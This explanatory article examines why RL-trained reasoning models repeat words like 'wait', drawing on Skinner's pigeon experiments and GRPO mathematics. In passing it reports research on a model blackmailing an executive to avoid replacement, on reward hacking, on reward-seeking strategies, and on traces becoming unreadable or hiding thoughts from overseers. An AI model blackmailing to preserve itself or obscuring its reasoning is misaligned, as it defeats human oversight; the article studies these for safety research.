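# Recurring Words in the Reasoning of RL-Trained Language Models: Functional or Superstitious

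## What are these recurring words, and where do they appear?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. For a competition problem, the trace may run to thousands of words of algebra, restarts and checks. OpenAI's o1 brought the approach to wide attention in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed in January 2025 with traces that anyone could read. Many traces are full of the word "wait". Some switch from English to Chinese and back partway through, and some contain words such as "marinade" that have no apparent connection to the problem.

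A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It produces them one at a time, and each one depends on those before it, so a "wait" early in a trace can change everything after it. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text in almost any style found in its training data but has no particular tendency to solve a problem and stop.

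Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples are worked solutions, the model picks up their phrasing along with their mathematics. Distillation is fine-tuning on traces that another model wrote.

In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts at problems with known answers instead of copying solutions. A program checks each final answer, and the training update makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this zero-RL when it is applied directly to a base model, with no fine-tuning on traces first.

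### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The most discussed zero-RL run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and a program scored the attempts. The update then raised the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the average for their problem and lowered it for tokens in attempts that scored below.

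The score combined an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. For mathematics, it was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). For programming problems, the checker ran the code against a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between opening and closing markers.

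DeepSeek-AI did not use a learned model to grade the reasoning, because it had seen reward hacking (high scores without the intended quality) with such graders in large training runs. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, to avoid biasing the content. Training included a weak penalty for drifting away from a recent copy of the model, which affected wording only by favouring phrasing the model already had.

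Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer throughout the run, and their wording changed. DeepSeek-AI singled out one passage in which an intermediate version of the model tries to find the sum of the real solutions of an equation with one square root inside another. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts over from the original equation.

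DeepSeek-AI presented this as a model learning to rethink, and the phrase "aha moment" became popular. But in the published excerpt, the second attempt repeats the algebra of the first, squaring both sides and preparing to square again, and the excerpt stops before any answer, so a reader can't tell whether the pause helped.

DeepSeek-AI counted ten reflective words in the model's output throughout training: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Three experts had each proposed words and merged their suggestions into this list. The total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages of training.

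That conclusion calls for caution because the charts appear to show total counts rather than counts per token, and longer responses contain more of any common word. Length could account for most of the five- to sevenfold rise. The surge in "wait" also roughly coincided with a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 and both length and accuracy jumped. Length is a weaker explanation for a word that went from almost nothing to a conspicuous spike, but without rates per token it is hard to separate the effect of longer responses from more frequent use of the word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also documents "Aha" and "wait" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL, so the word was not new to the model.

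Before starting RL on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned it on thousands of edited reasoning traces, a step it skipped for R1-Zero. To make these traces, it collected correct ones from R1-Zero and had human annotators rewrite some in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces following those examples, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or no pronoun, whereas R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek-AI states in the *Nature* supplement that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering choices and may win unwarranted trust from users. A chatty "Hmm, wait" in R1 may therefore come as much from the annotators' rewriting as from rewards in RL. DeepSeek-AI later distilled R1's style into six smaller models, using about 800,000 examples, and much research on reasoning traces uses those models.

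### The habits

Reflection markers are words and phrases that signal a second look, such as "wait", "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) includes a trace in which R1 works out how much fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. R1 correctly gets 3 bolts, then writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" and gets 3 again. It writes "hold on, let me think again", looks for another reading of the question, and still gets 3. It then writes "Alternatively" and goes through one more round with the same result. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination, and they found that R1's traces became more repetitive as mathematics problems got harder.

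"Wait" is by far the most common of these markers in R1. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a search for 17 expressions of this sort, from "recheck" to "think again", found that "wait" made up about 97.2% of the matches in R1's output. (That list leaves out everyday words like "but" and "however", which DeepSeek-AI had included in its own.)

How often the word appears varies a great deal from model to model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted it in the responses of many models to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They argue that the word mostly enters through training data. A few of their figures show the range:

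| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | 12.68 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.93 | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.25 | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.91 | 96.4% |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B-V1.1 | 0.44 | 95.8% |

The OLMo-3 model, trained with zero-RL, writes "wait" about once in 80 tokens. One of its solutions contains the word 36 times, including the unhelpful "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Qwen3.8-27B, a much more recent model, writes it about once in 1,100 tokens. The most accurate models in the table use the word least. This proves little because the models differ in size, age and training, but it is evidence against the idea that a strong reasoner has to write "wait" constantly.

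Language mixing is the use of a second language inside a trace. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, give the example of an English sentence containing "the ratio of相似 triangles", where the two Chinese characters mean "similar". They tested QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on MATH-500 in English and Chinese, and did not count formulas as English. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese problems, switching about seven times per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to the English ones.

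DeepSeek-AI reported language mixing as a fault of R1-Zero, and added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1. But Li and colleagues found that R1 mixed languages more often than R1-Zero on the Chinese problems, 27.1% of the time compared with 10.9%. They suspect this resulted from their sampling method, which always picked the most probable next token. If they are right, a model's rate of mixing depends partly on how researchers sample its text, so figures from different studies may not be directly comparable.

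Models mix languages mostly in the reasoning trace. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions in 15 languages and found that the final answers kept to the language of the question more closely than the traces did. English and Chinese questions produced the least mixing. With Arabic questions, one distilled model with 70 billion parameters wrote traces that mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese.

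The two habits can also occur together. Li and colleagues show a Chinese trace in which the model switches to English for "wait a minute" and then immediately returns to Chinese to do the check. The phrase looks like a set formula there, and they suggest that it may come from fine-tuning data.

Stock and out-of-place phrases are the strangest habit and the hardest to study. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a trace from OpenAI's GPT-5, chosen as an extreme case, in which intelligible notes about a piece of training code alternate with one-line remarks such as "Now sedation." and "Now overshadow." OpenAI's earlier model o3 repeatedly used other words, including "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions", and Kou and colleagues cite work in which o3's hard-to-read terms became more frequent during RL. Outsiders see little of this first-hand because, according to Quanta Magazine's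 *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces. This is one reason so much of the research concerns open models.

### The puzzle

R1-Zero's training rewarded correct answers and reasoning placed between the required markers. It did not reward the use of words such as "wait", so a trace full of them scored the same as a trace without them if both ended in the same answer.

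From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. These words appeared in answers, not reasoning traces, and training rewarded them directly, whereas no part of R1-Zero's reward directly favored "wait".

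So the words must have spread or survived for some other reason. They may help the model reach correct answers. If "wait" leads to a check that catches an error, the accuracy reward indirectly reinforces the word, and it might also reinforce a switch to Chinese if the Chinese term is shorter or more exact. Or the words may only have accompanied whatever did help, and the update strengthened them along with everything else in a successful attempt. The base model may also have produced these patterns before RL. DeepSeek-AI suggests this for language mixing, since the training text of DeepSeek-V3-Base was mostly Chinese and English.

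Whether these words serve a function matters to people who read traces as evidence of how a model reached its conclusion, because a "wait" that has no effect on the reasoning looks the same as one that marks a real correction. It also matters to whoever pays for the tokens. Marjanović and colleagues found that capping the length of R1's traces could cut costs significantly with little loss of accuracy.

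## What would make a recurring word functional or superstitious?

The idea that reward can strengthen a useless habit goes back to an experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. His 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described what hungry pigeons did when food arrived on a timer.

### Skinner's pigeons and the later experiments

Skinner kept each pigeon at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at a time, usually every 15 seconds. The food came on schedule regardless of what the bird did.

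Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers counting them agreed perfectly. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept pushing its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as though lifting a bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

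Skinner thought the birds' habits began by chance, because a bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when food appeared. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appears, which strengthens the habit, even though many repetitions bring no food. He compared the birds to card players who have rituals for changing their luck.

One of Skinner's birds hopped from side to side. After he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped, and it started hopping again when the food returned. Skinner then withheld food until the hopping died out again. When he restarted the timed feeding, the bird began walking around the cage instead. That fits his explanation that the ritual develops by chance, since a different one could then develop the next time.

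Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, kept closer records, logging each activity and when it occurred. Four of their pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Just after eating, some birds flapped their wings and some turned in circles, but all four eventually spent the end of the interval pecking at the wall that held the food hopper.

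Skinner's account does not easily explain how the pecking developed. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, the behaviour that most often coincided with the arrival of food. By that account, chance pairing should have strengthened this behaviour, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that a theory of learning needs one set of principles for where behaviour comes from and another for how reward selects among existing behaviours.

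Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested chance pairing more directly. They first gave four pigeons food every 15 seconds, and all four behaved in nearly the same way. The birds often circled away after eating, then returned to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. Unlike Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons, they did not peck the wall. The pattern appeared within the first two days.

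In the next experiment, Timberlake and Lucas trained two new birds to peck and two to turn in circles, so that the trained behaviour would often coincide with food once the food came on a timer. The trained behaviour soon faded, and the usual behaviour at the wall replaced it. With another group, they withheld food for 12 sessions and then restarted the timer. These birds went back to the wall, whereas Skinner's hopping bird had picked up a new ritual. They also tested cancelling the food whenever a bird was near the wall. All four birds in that test still began by going there, and three did so less as the days passed, but one kept it up.

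Timberlake and Lucas concluded that Skinner's explanation was wrong. They argued that frequent food brings out feeding behaviour that pigeons already have, though reward can modify its final form. They acknowledged that they could not entirely rule out that accidental reward helps keep the behaviour going.

In a later book, *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner wrote that he was "quite sure" of his original observation and had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. Part of the disagreement is over how to describe what the birds did. A swinging head and a sidestep can be described as two birds' separate rituals, or as one shared pattern because both happen at the hopper wall. The later experiments are better evidence because they recorded behaviour systematically and tried to change it with real rewards.

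The same reasoning applies to words. If many separately trained models all come to write "wait", the cause is probably something they share, such as their training text, rather than chance. The word might also be common because it is useful everywhere, so a shared habit may still be functional. An odd word that appears in only one company's models is more likely to be an accident.

### Two questions

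Calling a habit superstitious means claiming that it became frequent by accident and that it does nothing now. Skinner didn't need to test the second claim for his pigeons, because he had built the apparatus so that no behaviour could affect the food. Nobody has arranged anything similar for a language model, so each claim needs its own evidence. Studies that trace a word through training test the first claim. Studies that delete or insert words test the second, since they mostly examine only the finished model, as Kou and colleagues point out.

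Some terms describe a habit's history. An inherited habit came from the model's training text before RL began. A superstitious habit grew stronger through rewards it did not help to earn. A vestigial habit once helped to earn reward but no longer does, like an organ that has lost its purpose. Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), which applied that comparison to reasoning traces, uses the term more broadly for any pattern that accompanied high reward in training but serves no purpose for the model. The narrower sense is useful here because a word that used to help leaves different evidence in earlier versions of the model than a word that never did.

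Other terms describe what a word does now. A functional habit raises the chance of a correct answer. A placeholder also helps, but only because each extra token gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer, so any other word would work as well. A symptom reliably accompanies some internal state, such as doubt, without contributing to the answer. For example, *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that many uses of "wait" occur near a sudden jump in the probability of the answer, but the word could mark that jump without causing it.

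A habit can have one label of each sort. "Wait" could be both inherited and functional if the model picked it up from its training text and the checks it introduces catch errors. The table lists what each label predicts about accuracy.

| Habit | Delete the word | Insert it more often | Replace it with another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Falls | May rise, if the model was checking too little | Falls, unless the new word leads to the same reasoning |
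| Placeholder | Falls | May rise | No change |
| Symptom | No change | No change | No change |
| Superstitious | No change, unless the word has since acquired a use | No change, with the same exception | No change, with the same exception |
| Vestigial | No change now, but a fall in an earlier version of the model | No change now | No change now |
| Inherited | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

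Of these tests, only replacement can distinguish a functional word from a placeholder, so deleting "wait" isn't enough. Tests of the finished model's accuracy can't distinguish a symptom, a superstition and a vestige, because removing or replacing any of them should leave accuracy unchanged. Researchers have to examine the model's internal state as it writes the word to identify a symptom, and they need earlier versions of the model from the same training run to tell a vestige from a superstition.

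### Where the comparison with pigeons fails

A model's reward depends on what it writes, whereas the pigeons got food regardless of their behaviour. Most of the trace may well have helped to produce the answer. At most, some of the tokens contribute nothing, and training can still reinforce those because the tokens around them led to reward.

Showing that a behavior has no effect is also harder in a model than in a pigeon. A pigeon that turns in a circle doesn't affect the clock that controls its food, but each token in a trace influences the later ones, so even a word the model picked up by accident may affect the answer.

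*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) offers a closer comparison. An athlete happens to wear red socks in some important games, wins, and then wears them to every important game afterwards. The wins depended on how the athlete played, but not on the socks.

### Rival explanations for strange traces

The athlete illustrates one of six explanations that 1a3orn gives for why reasoning traces can turn strange, or even unreadable, after long RL. 1a3orn calls this explanation "spandrels", biologists' term for by-products of evolution. Suppose a model reasons well, then stumbles and repeats a word, and still gets the right answer. Training strengthens the good reasoning and the stumble together. Such a spandrel is a superstitious habit, and 1a3orn expects that removing it would harm the model's performance little or not at all.

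The explanation that worries AI safety researchers most is that the model is developing a new and better language. On this account, words acquire private meanings that let the model think more compactly, and the trace gradually becomes unreadable to humans because the new language works well. If so, removing the strange words should make the model perform much worse, and their frequencies should roughly follow the pattern of human languages, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

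Strange text might be useful without being a language. 1a3orn suggests that a model stuck on one approach may benefit from a stretch of filler, which pushes the failed reasoning further back in the text, much as a person stuck on a problem goes for a walk. If this explanation, called "context refresh", is right, the filler should come in large chunks, and removing it should do some harm. Models that can use outside tools should also produce less filler, since using a tool is another way to break the pattern. The filler would be close to a placeholder, because one kind might work as well as another, but it would help by adding distance from the failed reasoning rather than by adding computation.

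Under two of the explanations, the recurring words don't help the model. In natural drift, a model's language gradually changes because the reward doesn't require ordinary usage. Forcing the model back to ordinary language should then not hurt its performance. 1a3orn believes it does, and so doubts that drift is the full explanation. In "conflicting shards", two learned routines start at once and interfere with each other, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. This should happen mostly on unusual questions, and it should not become much more common as training goes on.

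The last explanation is that the model deliberately hides its thoughts from human readers. 1a3orn finds this hard to believe because there is no obvious way for the model to learn to do it if the developer does not train on the content of the traces. If this explanation were right, strange words should also be more common in tests where the model has something to hide, but o3's "marinade" was, if anything, slightly more frequent on science puzzles.

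1a3orn mainly concludes that people have focused too much on explanations in which the strange text is useful thought. A word can also recur for different reasons at different times. It might start as a spandrel, a by-product with no function of its own, then turn out to refresh the context and persist because that is useful. Such a word would be superstitious in origin but functional now, so how a word arose and what it currently does are separate questions.

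The list omits inheritance from human text, which makes sense for 1a3orn's purpose because text that resembles no human language can hardly have come from that source. But "wait" is an ordinary English word, and inheritance is one of the first explanations to test for such words.

Repeated words may also come from later training. In a 2026 discussion of the essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, Bronson Schoen, who has studied o3's traces, wrote that the loops of repeated words in OpenAI's models seem to come almost entirely from safety training done after the RL on problems. According to Schoen, the earlier RL changed what words meant but did not produce the extreme repetition. If that is right, the text that looks most superstitious may not come from rewards for correct answers.

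### Why interventions are hard to interpret

Deleting or inserting a word looks like a clean test, but three problems affect nearly every experiment of this kind.

A model banned from writing "wait" may begin the same check with "but" or "let me verify", in which case the ban removes the word but not the checking. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that blocks "wait" wherever the model gives it a low probability, and notes that other words could still open the reflections the model needed. If accuracy does not change under such a ban, the checks might be useless, or they might only not need this particular word.

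A broader ban closes some of these routes. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocks 17 keywords, including "hmm", "but", "maybe", "check" and "again", along with every token that contains one of them. Applied literally, this rule also blocks "know", which contains "now", and "many", which contains "any". Without exceptions for such words, a fall in accuracy could come from the loss of everyday vocabulary rather than the loss of reflection.

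Substitution can also happen during training. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait," and then applied RL. "Wait," disappeared, while "Next," became almost five times as common. "Next," does not signal a second look, so it may have replaced "Wait," as a sentence opener without taking on any role in checking.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* that substitution can hide differences in how much sentences matter. They studied a scenario in which a model, acting as a company's AI assistant, learns that an executive plans to replace it and that it has the means to blackmail him. They removed one sentence of the trace at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Every type of sentence seemed about equally important, but the model often wrote the removed idea again later. When they counted only the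 continuations in which the idea never came back, sentences that formed a plan stood out as important, and sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect on its decision. A study that deletes "wait" once and ignores what the model writes next could miss a similar difference.

Edited text is also unfamiliar to the model, which learned in training to continue traces it had written itself. It may do badly when a word is pasted in or blocked simply because it would not have written the resulting trace. An experiment by Andy Arditi, reported by Biddulph, shows this difficulty. RL had taught a model to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time with its usual written reasoning. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, the figure fell to 73.6%, or to 81.3% if the prompt was also changed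 to no longer ask for reasoning.

Biddulph takes this as evidence that the reasoning was vestigial, and attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format. The change of prompt gives some support to this, since accuracy improved by almost eight points when the instructions matched what the model had to do. But a gap of 18 points remains, and the experiment doesn't show whether the format caused it or the reasoning was partly functional.

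Unfamiliar text can also make an effect look too small. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, a pause or an ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other traces barely changed how often the model used blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. On mathematics problems, however, the model ignored handwritten insertions only 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. A pasted "wait" may therefore understate or overstate the effect of a natural one.

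Finally, easy questions leave little room for accuracy to change. A check can only help when the answer would otherwise have been wrong, which is rare on easy questions. Many of the models that Kou and colleagues tested score between 90% and 96% on MATH-500. At 95% accuracy, the margin of sampling error on 500 problems is about plus or minus two percentage points, so a habit that corrected one answer in a hundred would be hard to distinguish from noise. Similarly, inserting words can raise a score of 96% by at most four points.

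The loan task is an extreme case because a model needs no written reasoning to notice that an applicant is Canadian. Timberlake and Lucas had a similar difficulty when they rewarded pigeons for staying near the hopper wall, since one bird may already have been spending too much time there for the reward to make a difference. Problems that a model solves about half the time are a better test because accuracy can then either rise or fall.

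## How can reinforcement learning strengthen a word that does nothing?

Each of R1-Zero's attempts received a single score, which the training method used to adjust the probabilities of thousands of tokens. The way a method makes these adjustments determines when a useless word can become more common.

### One score for every token

DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a standard choice. It compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. An answer's advantage, A, is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

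A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The advantage sets the direction and strength of the push on each token. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that it is the same at every position in the answer. If an answer has an advantage of +1, its key step, every comma and every "wait" get +1 too. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer is going partway through. GRPO omits the critic, which saves computation but leaves only the final score as a signal.

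Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that GRPO maximises in roughly this form:

Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

The outer sum runs over the answers and the inner one over the tokens of each answer. Tᵢ is the answer's length, and rᵢₜ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. This ratio starts at 1 and changes over several training steps on the same batch. Once it passes a limit, often 20% above or below 1, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. It is simpler to leave out the division by length and the clipping at first.

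### Chance pairings average out

Suppose eight answers to a problem all begin the same way and reach a point where the model either writes "hmm" or goes straight on. It writes "hmm" half the time, and the word has no effect on what follows. Four of the answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other four earn 0. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. By luck, "hmm" appears in three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones.

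The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If "hmm" has probability p, an answer containing it pushes its logit by A × (1 − p). An answer without it pushes the logit by A × (−p), because making another token more likely makes "hmm" less likely.

| Answers | Number | Advantage | Push from each | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with "hmm" | 3 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
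| Wrong, with "hmm" | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, without "hmm" | 1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, without "hmm" | 3 | −1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The total is +2, or +0.25 per answer, so the update makes a useless word more likely. Luck could just as easily have put "hmm" in one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the average would have been −0.25. When the word appears in exactly four of the eight answers, each of these splits has a probability of about 23%.

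The general result follows from the same formula. Let x be 1 if the model writes the word and 0 if it doesn't, so that each answer's push is A(x − p). If the reward is independent of the word, given the text before it, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

average of A(x − p) = (average of A) × (average of x − p) = 0

The second factor is zero because p is the average of x, even if the first is not. An idle word gains nothing on average, even at a point from which the model nearly always succeeds, because the answers without it succeed just as often.

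The preceding text fixes the probability of each token, and a random draw then picks one, so each token is in effect a small randomised experiment. If traces with the word succeed more often than traces without it from the same starting point, the difference is due to either the word or luck. Training therefore doesn't strengthen a word merely because it tends to appear in traces that are going well. In the last two rows of the table, answers without the word also change its probability, and Skinner's explanation of his pigeons has no equivalent to this.

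The remaining effect is random drift. In groups of eight with half the answers correct, the typical push from luck on a word used half the time is about 0.18. A word that raised accuracy by one percentage point would get an average push of only 0.005. But lucky pushes largely cancel over time while steady ones add up, so the useful word's steady push would exceed the noise after about 1,250 groups. R1-Zero's training included more than 330,000 groups, though only a fraction of them would have provided a test of any particular word in a similar place. A long run can therefore strengthen words that help a little, while useless words drift up and down in frequency.

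The probability of using a word wanders more slowly as it nears 0% or 100%, because few groups contain both answers with the word and answers without it, and because a given change in the logit changes the probability less. At a probability of 1%, the typical change in probability is about 127 times smaller than at 50%.

Drift has a slight average effect on how predictable a choice becomes. Chen and colleagues calculated that, under random rewards, a choice between two options becomes more predictable on average if the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and less predictable above that. So drift has no steady tendency to make a model use a word every time.

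### Useful and useless copies of the same word

One set of weights produces the probability of "wait" after every possible text, but the derivation treats each point in a trace separately, as if these probabilities could change independently. Suppose "wait" often exposes a mistake after a long calculation but does nothing after "2 + 2 = 4". Unless the model learns to tell the two situations apart, updates that make "wait" more likely after long calculations will also steadily make it more likely after easy sums, where it is useless.

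Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spillover in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*. They compared the probability of each token just before and just after a GRPO step. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction from the one their answer's advantage would suggest. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probability of token j is:

(η/N) × ( Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σₖ Aₖ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ )

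Here η is the step size, N is the number of tokens in the batch, and gⱼ is the change in the weights that would most increase the log-probability of token j. The sum covers every other token k in the batch. Token k has a large influence on token j if the same change in the weights makes both more likely.

Cheng and colleagues found that training on one token affects the probability of another mainly when the two are copies of the same token and the model gave both a low probability. In their approximation, which uses only the model's last layer, the size of this effect is proportional to (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), where pⱼ and pₖ are the probabilities of the two copies. For two copies of "wait", this product is 0.64 if each has a probability of 20% and 0.0025 if each has a probability of 95%. They tested this by leaving selected tokens out of the update. Low-probability copies of the same token had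 raised the probability of the token under study in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

Spillover can also protect against superstition. If "hmm" appears equally often in correct and wrong answers to a problem, the upward and downward pushes on it should cancel, while tokens found mostly in correct answers are still pushed up. This cancellation hypothesis would explain how GRPO learns which tokens matter without a critic. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on correct answers, most of the boost went to formatting and template tokens. When they included wrong answers, the boost shifted towards words that express the reasoning. They also had the model continue many times from the same point, with and without a given token. The tokens that GRPO had boosted led to correct answers more often than those it had suppressed.

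The protection depends on how the training software batches answers. Many systems spread the answers to one problem across several updates, so opposing pushes arrive at different times and cancel less well. Cheng and colleagues kept each problem's answers together and balanced the numbers of correct and wrong ones. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Ordinary training of this model had collapsed, and much of the gain may come from avoiding that. A more stable model improved only from 49.1% to 50.8%.

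When nearly all the answers in a batch were correct or nearly all were wrong, the boosted tokens were hardly better than the suppressed ones, and sometimes worse. Words that do nothing should therefore be hardest to filter out on problems that are much too easy or much too hard for the model.

### Habits that travel together

A word can also become more common without becoming more likely at any particular point. A model might write some traces in a chatty style, with "hmm" in 80% of them, and others in a formal style, with "hmm" in 10%. If the model checks its work more in the chatty traces and so succeeds more often, training might raise their share from 20% to 90%. The share of all traces containing "hmm" would then rise from 24% to 73%, even though the word did nothing and training did not consistently favor the word itself.

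*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this with a simple model that stores a separate probability for each possible output. Reward depended on an output's hidden quality, and some outputs also had a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait's spread closely followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait becomes more common to the extent that it varies together with success. A trait that no output had could not spread, however strongly it might have correlated with quality. The simulated model chooses a whole output at once, so reinforcing a good output also reinforces any trait it has. A language model writes token by token and could in principle keep the checking and drop the "hmm", but the reward does not favor doing so.

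Teun van der Weij and colleagues address why traits in general spread in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, and they tested it on several kinds of RL training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis about reward-seeking with a toy mathematical model.

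The same logic may apply to words. A check introduced by "wait" can help in geometry, chemistry and programming, so varied training would strengthen it across many subjects, while a phrase that helps only in geometry would be strengthened only there. "Wait" could then also become more common in places where it does nothing. But variety doesn't help strengthen a word that is useless everywhere.

### Words that lengthen the answer

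Dividing by the length of each answer also breaks the zero result, because each token in a long answer gets a smaller push than each token in a short one. Suppose the model writes "wait" half the time at some point, and the word leads to a paragraph of rechecking that never changes the outcome but turns a 1,000-token answer into one of 1,250 tokens. If both versions are wrong, with an advantage of −1, the longer one pushes the logit of "wait" down by 0.0004 and the shorter one pushes it up by 0.0005, which leaves a small steady push in favour of the word. If both versions are correct, the signs reverse, and training discourages the word.

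A wordy habit that does nothing would therefore become more common at points where the model usually fails and less common where it usually succeeds. This makes the habit harder to interpret, because a useful check would also be concentrated where the model is likely to fail. The formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size in a real run. A stray "hmm" that adds one token to a thousand would hardly be affected.

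Some versions of GRPO don't have this bias. Cheng and colleagues divide by the total length of all the answers in the group, so tokens in long and short answers have equal weight.

### Clipping and random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence that random rewards can strengthen a habit. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

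Even before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python-like code in its solutions, although it could not run the code. Random rewards also raised the frequency of this "code reasoning" from 65% of answers to more than 90%. Code reasoning goes along with better accuracy in these models, but random rewards can't have selected it for that accuracy, because correct and wrong answers were equally likely to be rewarded. By the definitions used here, the habit grew superstitiously but was probably functional.

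Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping. With a limit of 20%, training stops pushing up the probability of a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token that starts at 80% can rise to 96% before it hits the limit, and one that starts above about 83% can never hit it. Clipping therefore limits the gains of unlikely tokens more than those of likely ones, and the model shifts towards what it already tended to write. On this account, RL could amplify a word inherited from the training text even if the rewards carried no information.

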